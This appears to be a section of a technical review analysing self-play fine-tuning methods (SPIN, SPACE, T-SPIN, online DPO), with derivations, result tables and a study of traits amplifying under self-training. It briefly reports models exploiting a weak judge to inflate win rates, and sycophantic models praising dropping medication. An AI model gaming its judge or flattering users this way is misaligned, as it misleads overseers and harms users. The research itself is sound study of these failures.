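Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, propose a reference between the two, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{t-1}^{\alpha}\,\pi_0^{1-\alpha}$. With a fixed reward, $k$ ideal rounds then count as

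$$1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^{k-1} = \frac{1-\alpha^k}{1-\alpha}$$

rounds. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the value in their reported results, three rounds count as 2.85, and no number of rounds can count as more than 20. The mixture therefore does little in a short run but puts a limit on a long one. When they set $\alpha$ below 0.8, the model stayed so close to its starting point that its benchmark scores barely rose.

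### Self-play with fixed preferred text

In self-play, the preferred responses come from an existing dataset and the rejected ones from the model itself. This resembles the older generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones while a generator learns to fool it. GANs worked well for images, but according to Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023), in *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, similar designs for text did not improve on ordinary likelihood training. They put GPT-2 into a text GAN meant to promote varied wording and trained it from scratch on image captions. After two passes through the data, it wrote only the token "a". The discriminator had given an opening "a" a reward of almost 870 and other words at most 11, a gap that probably made the bonus for rare words too small to have an effect.

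Chen and colleagues replace the two networks with two versions of one language model. Their method, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), trains the new version to prefer the dataset's response $y$ to a response $y'$ sampled from the old version $\pi_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

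This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and a reference model that is updated every round. Chen and colleagues describe the preferred text as human, although it comes from the ChatGPT-generated dataset mentioned earlier.

The reward is no longer fixed, because the rejected responses change as the model does. Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

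where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the preferred text. An answer that the model gives too rarely becomes more likely, and one that it gives too often becomes less likely. Once the two distributions match, the ratio is 1 and the update changes nothing.

They conclude that the process naturally converges to the preferred text. But a process can have a resting point and still move away from it after a small disturbance. Let $e_t(y) = \log[\pi_t(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)]$ be the model's deviation for one answer. Taking logarithms of the update and subtracting $\log \pi_{\text{data}}$ gives

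$$e_{t+1}(y) = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\,e_t(y) + \text{a constant shared by all answers}.$$

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is negligible when the deviations are small. Each round therefore multiplies a small deviation by $1 - 1/\lambda$. The table shows what happens to a model whose odds of giving one answer rather than another start at twice the correct value.

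| λ | Multiplier | Odds after one ideal round, relative to the preferred text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.74 times |
| 1 | 0 | equal |
| 0.5 | −1 | half |
| 0.1 | −9 | 1/512 |

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the update overshoots the target. When $\lambda$ is below 1/2, the model ends up further from the target than it started, and the next round overshoots in the opposite direction and leaves it further away still.

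Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ in most of their rounds, and their model improved, so real runs must stop far short of this optimum. If training covers only a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the optimum, measured in log-probabilities, the multiplier becomes $1 - \eta/\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the multiplier is 0.5, and the deviation halves each round. At this $\lambda$, deviations shrink as long as $\eta$ is below 0.2. A small learning rate and few passes through the data therefore help keep SPIN stable, and training to convergence in each round could make it unstable.

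### How SPIN behaved over the rounds

Chen and colleagues number their rounds from 0, as do the later papers on self-play. They started from a Zephyr model that had already gone through SFT on the same dialogues. Its benchmark average rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over rounds 0 to 3, with smaller gains each round (2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points). Another pass of SFT on the dialogues, without self-play, lowered the average to 57.23. Generating fresh samples worked better than training longer on the samples from round 0, which soon stopped helping and did not reach the score of round 1.

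They read the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached its limit. However, they had cut the learning rate to a fifth for rounds 2 and 3, and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last round. With those settings, the model could hardly have changed much even if it had more to learn.

After round 0, they also trained on the previous round's samples, a step the formula leaves out. Alami and colleagues tested how much this mattered using Gemma-2B, a smaller model. When the rejected responses came only from the latest model, the average score stayed at 46.6 to 46.7 over three rounds. When half came from the model before it, the score rose from 46.7 to 47.6, with most of the difference in mathematics. This supports keeping some older samples, but a one-point gap on a small model is modest evidence.

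Alami and colleagues regard mixing in the older model's samples as regularisation. In the small-deviation calculation, though, adding these samples leaves the threshold for $\lambda$ at 1/2. The benefit may come from learning from more varied mistakes rather than from a steadier update.

### Separate terms for the two responses

In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran self-play for five rounds and found that SPIN's gains did not last. They started from Mistral-7B, used 50,000 preferred responses from the same dialogues, and also adapted IPO and SimPO for self-play. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. Before self-play, the model scored 37.7.

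| Method | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 38.3 | 32.9 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 34.7 |
| SimPO version | 39.7 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 34.4 |
| IPO version | 41.0 | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| SPACE | 41.3 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 46.0 |

SPIN's score dropped and recovered once before falling by more than five points after round 2, so the run was erratic rather than in steady decline. The SimPO version's score fell in every round after round 1. The IPO version's score stayed about level, which fits IPO's finite target for the gap in each round.

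The decline is milder in the average over ten tests. SPIN peaked at 49.3 in round 2 and ended at 48.6, just above the starting 48.4. The SimPO version's average appears to recover in round 4 only because its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, jumped from 30.0 to 39.4 while its other scores hardly changed. This isolated jump may be an error in the published table. SPACE rose in every round, from 50.2 to 52.4.

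SPACE scores the preferred and the rejected response separately. With equal numbers of both, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) + \log \sigma\left(-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

One term in SPACE's loss raises the probability of the preferred response, and the other lowers the probability of the model's own sample. DPO gave outcomes A and B in the opening section the same loss, although both responses became far less likely in B. SPACE gives A a loss of 0.127 and B a loss of 20, so the model can no longer lower the loss by making both responses less likely.

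The measurements from round 0 are consistent with this. Under SPIN, the scores of both the preferred text and the model's own samples fell while the margin between them grew, a pattern called likelihood displacement. Under SPACE, the preferred text's score rose.

Wang and colleagues instead argue that SPIN is unstable because the gap between the model's samples and the preferred text disappears once they match, which makes the loss constant and any weights optimal. That would explain stagnation better than decline, because a constant loss has no gradient and so doesn't change the weights. The argument also applies only when the two responses in a pair are identical. Chen and colleagues prove that if the distributions match but the responses differ, the current model is still an optimum of SPIN's loss. Displacement and overshooting are more plausible reasons for scores to get worse.

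SPACE's stability may not come entirely from its use of two separate terms. Its ideal update reaches the preferred text's distribution in one round, as SPIN's does at $\lambda = 1$. Comparing SPACE with SPIN at that setting would help distinguish the effect of the two terms from that of $\lambda$. Using three or seven times as many of the model's own samples raised the average score by about a point in round 0 but did not raise it in round 2.

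### T-SPIN and its entropy term

In 2026 some of the same researchers proposed a method that compares three responses. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, train the model to prefer the dataset's response $y$ to its latest sample $y'$, and that sample to one from the initial model, $y_0$. With their default settings, the loss of this method, T-SPIN, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) + 0.1\,\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

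Training omits the second comparison in round 0, when the latest model is still the initial one. In later rounds, this comparison continues to provide a training signal even if the model's samples have become hard to distinguish from the preferred text.

SPIN's derivation penalises distance from the previous model. T-SPIN's loss has no reference model because its derivation rewards entropy instead, meaning probability spread over many answers. If $c(y)$ is the score that training assigns to a response, the best model has probabilities proportional to $e^{c(y)}$, so the score is the response's log-probability. The entropy term drops out at this step, and nothing in the final loss measures entropy.

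Despite its name, the term therefore gives no direct protection against narrowing, but it does change the ideal update. With the first comparison alone, the ideal next model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_t$. Suppose the preferred text has two answers in the proportion 80:20 and the model already matches them. The ideal next model would give 50:50, and the one after that would return to 80:20. Unlike SPIN, T-SPIN would not stay at the preferred distribution, although real training is again too short to reach these extremes.

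Wang and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B with 50,000 preferred responses. The scores are averages over ten tests, and the starting model scored 38.6.

| Method | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| T-SPIN without the initial model's samples | 39.8 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| T-SPIN | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

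SPIN lost only half a point after its peak, a much smaller decline than Mistral-7B's in mathematics, and its instruction-following score kept rising until the end. The comparison with the initial model's samples helped most in round 1. Without it, the average held steady in later rounds, but GSM8K accuracy fluctuated between 29.9% and 41.7%.

Removing the reference also helped, since putting it back while keeping all three responses gave a lower average in every round. In round 1 of SPIN, the preferred text had a higher score but a lower log-probability in nearly half of the pairs. T-SPIN avoids this mismatch by training directly on the log-probabilities. But it also loses the anchor, and a summed score without a reference favours short responses. Benchmark accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether this changes the length or variety of the model's answers.

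### When the preferred text comes from the model too

Without outside text, T-SPIN's second comparison can push a model steadily in one direction. Roe and colleagues studied this kind of drift in models they had seeded with one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), sycophancy, hopelessness and misanthropy. After each round, GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's level in round 4 or later.

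In one series, the models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings, and each round fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on the latest documents. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. In the examples with Qwen3-32B, it grew when each round used 30 documents and held steady or faded with 50. This pattern is expected from sampling noise, which has more effect in small samples.

Ordinary SFT on answers to questions gave similarly fragile results. When Roe and colleagues repeated runs in which a trait had grown, keeping the seeded model but changing the random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts, most of them with hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, it grew in 1 of 170. The second figure overstates the fragility because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16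 raised the trait's score from above 5 to above 40.

DPO behaved differently. In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained for one pass on 40 to 160 pairs per round. The preferred answers came from the latest checkpoint and the rejected answers came from the initial model, and no judge compared their quality. Each round started from the latest checkpoint, which was also the reference model.

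| Starting weights and reference | Source of rejected answers | Effect on the "lucky" trait |
|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint | Initial model | Grew in every run with at least 80 pairs |
| Latest checkpoint | Checkpoint one round older | Also grew reliably |
| Initial model | Initial model | Mostly stayed level |

Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. In the early rounds the trait scores were close to the initial model's, so a difference too small for the judge to detect was enough to start the growth.

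### Why restarting stopped the growth

The formula by Pan and colleagues for DPO's target suggests an explanation. Let $u$ be the shift in the log-odds of a trait since the initial model. If the preferred answers have a shift of $u$ and the rejected ones have none, the exact optimum adds $u/\beta$ to the reference's own shift. Suppose again that training covers only a fraction $\eta$ of the distance. The next shift is then

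$$\underbrace{u\,\Big(1 + \frac{\eta}{\beta}\Big)}_{\text{continue from the last checkpoint}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{u\,\frac{\eta}{\beta}}_{\text{restart}}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the shift grows by half each round if training continues and halves each round if it restarts. After four rounds, the shift is 5.1 times its original size in the continued run and 0.06 times in the restarted run.

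Restarting therefore protects only while each round is short. If every round reached its optimum at $\beta = 0.1$, the shift would grow elevenfold per round with continued training and tenfold with restarts. In one result consistent with this, Roe and colleagues found that the trait grew with restarts only when they combined a constant learning rate with a large set of pairs. However, the growth stopped after the second round, which this simple model does not predict.

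Using the previous checkpoint's answers as the rejected samples, instead of the initial model's, should slow the growth of the shift, because the chosen and rejected answers then differ only by the latest change. In the example, each step would be half as large as the one before, and the shift would level off at twice its first value. The shift would still go in the same direction, so more recent rejected samples do not remove the problem.

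Continuing from the last checkpoint is not enough to cause growth. Qwen3-4B-Instruct showed no significant growth when it trained continuously on its own documents without any rejected text. Continual SFT on hopeless answers amplified the trait in 16 of 30 repeated runs, but restarting amplified it in 20 of 30, so continuing did not make growth more likely. In DPO, the fixed comparison with the initial model sets the direction of training, and continued training accumulates the steps in that direction.

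Roe and colleagues cannot tell how much of the protection comes from the starting weights and how much from the reference, because a restart in their experiments resets both to the initial model. The first calculation in this section suggests that keeping the original reference would limit the drift even if the weights carried over, but that combination still needs a test.

### What happened to the text

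When a trait grew, the writing usually got worse, as with the emojis after SFT and the shrinking sentences after continual DPO described earlier. Models trained by SFT on hopeless answers got stuck in loops of apologies. Coherence ratings fell much less under continual DPO than under SFT.

Sycophancy was an exception to the loss of coherence. In SFT runs where it grew, the answers still read fluently while praising plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. They also came to follow a template of escalating praise. Checking for broken text can therefore miss a growing trait.

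The researchers also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They sampled five answers to each prompt from the model and calculated the branching factor like perplexity, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers.

In the "lucky" runs, the branching factor rose together with the trait. In the three runs where coherence dropped sharply, the branching factor rose at first and then fell steeply after round 2 or 3. All three used the most aggressive settings, combining at least 120 pairs per round with a $\beta$ of 0.025 or 0.05. Roe and colleagues take the initial rise as evidence that growth of a trait differs from collapse into a single answer. This interpretation is reasonable for individual tokens, but the branching factor, like other word-level measures, can miss answers that converge in meaning.

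The study's scores are noisy because they come from twelve questions per trait and a single judge. The DPO experiments used one small model and at most a few hundred pairs per round. The rule of always preferring the latest answers is also harsher than ordinary feedback, where people would eventually reject an extreme answer. The contrast between continuing and restarting is more convincing than the exact rates, because it held across traits and many values of $\beta$.

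### Fresh pairs against a fixed reference

A fixed reference doesn't guarantee a stable run, as Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO. At each step, the current model wrote several answers and a judge model chose the better one in each selected pair. Training continued from the latest weights, but the reference remained the original SFT model. They tracked the win rate against that SFT model and accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

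With DeBERTa, a small and relatively weak judge, some models reached win rates above 90% while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The same judge labelled the training pairs and decided the win rate, so a model could raise its win rate by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Stronger judges produced smaller gains in win rate and less damage to accuracy. With the larger Skywork reward model, Qwen3-1.7B won only about 50% to 60% of comparisons.

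The damage also varied greatly between random seeds. The table shows the change in benchmark accuracy, in points, for Gemma-2B trained to give harmless answers, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Judge | Random choice of pairs | Active choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| DeBERTa | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |

The standard deviations for random choice are large because some runs collapsed and others did not. A developer who tried only one seed could easily have judged the settings safe.

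The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs whose DPO scores differed most. It prevented collapse in Gemma-2B but made much less difference to the other models, and it did not consistently raise the win rate. It also took about 20 times as long per cycle. For most runs, repeating the training with a few different seeds and checking benchmarks along the way would be a better use of that time.

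These results are consistent with the calculation for a fixed reference. A fixed reference keeps the optimum from moving further away each round, but with a small $\beta$ or a poor judge, the model can stop working well long before it reaches that optimum.
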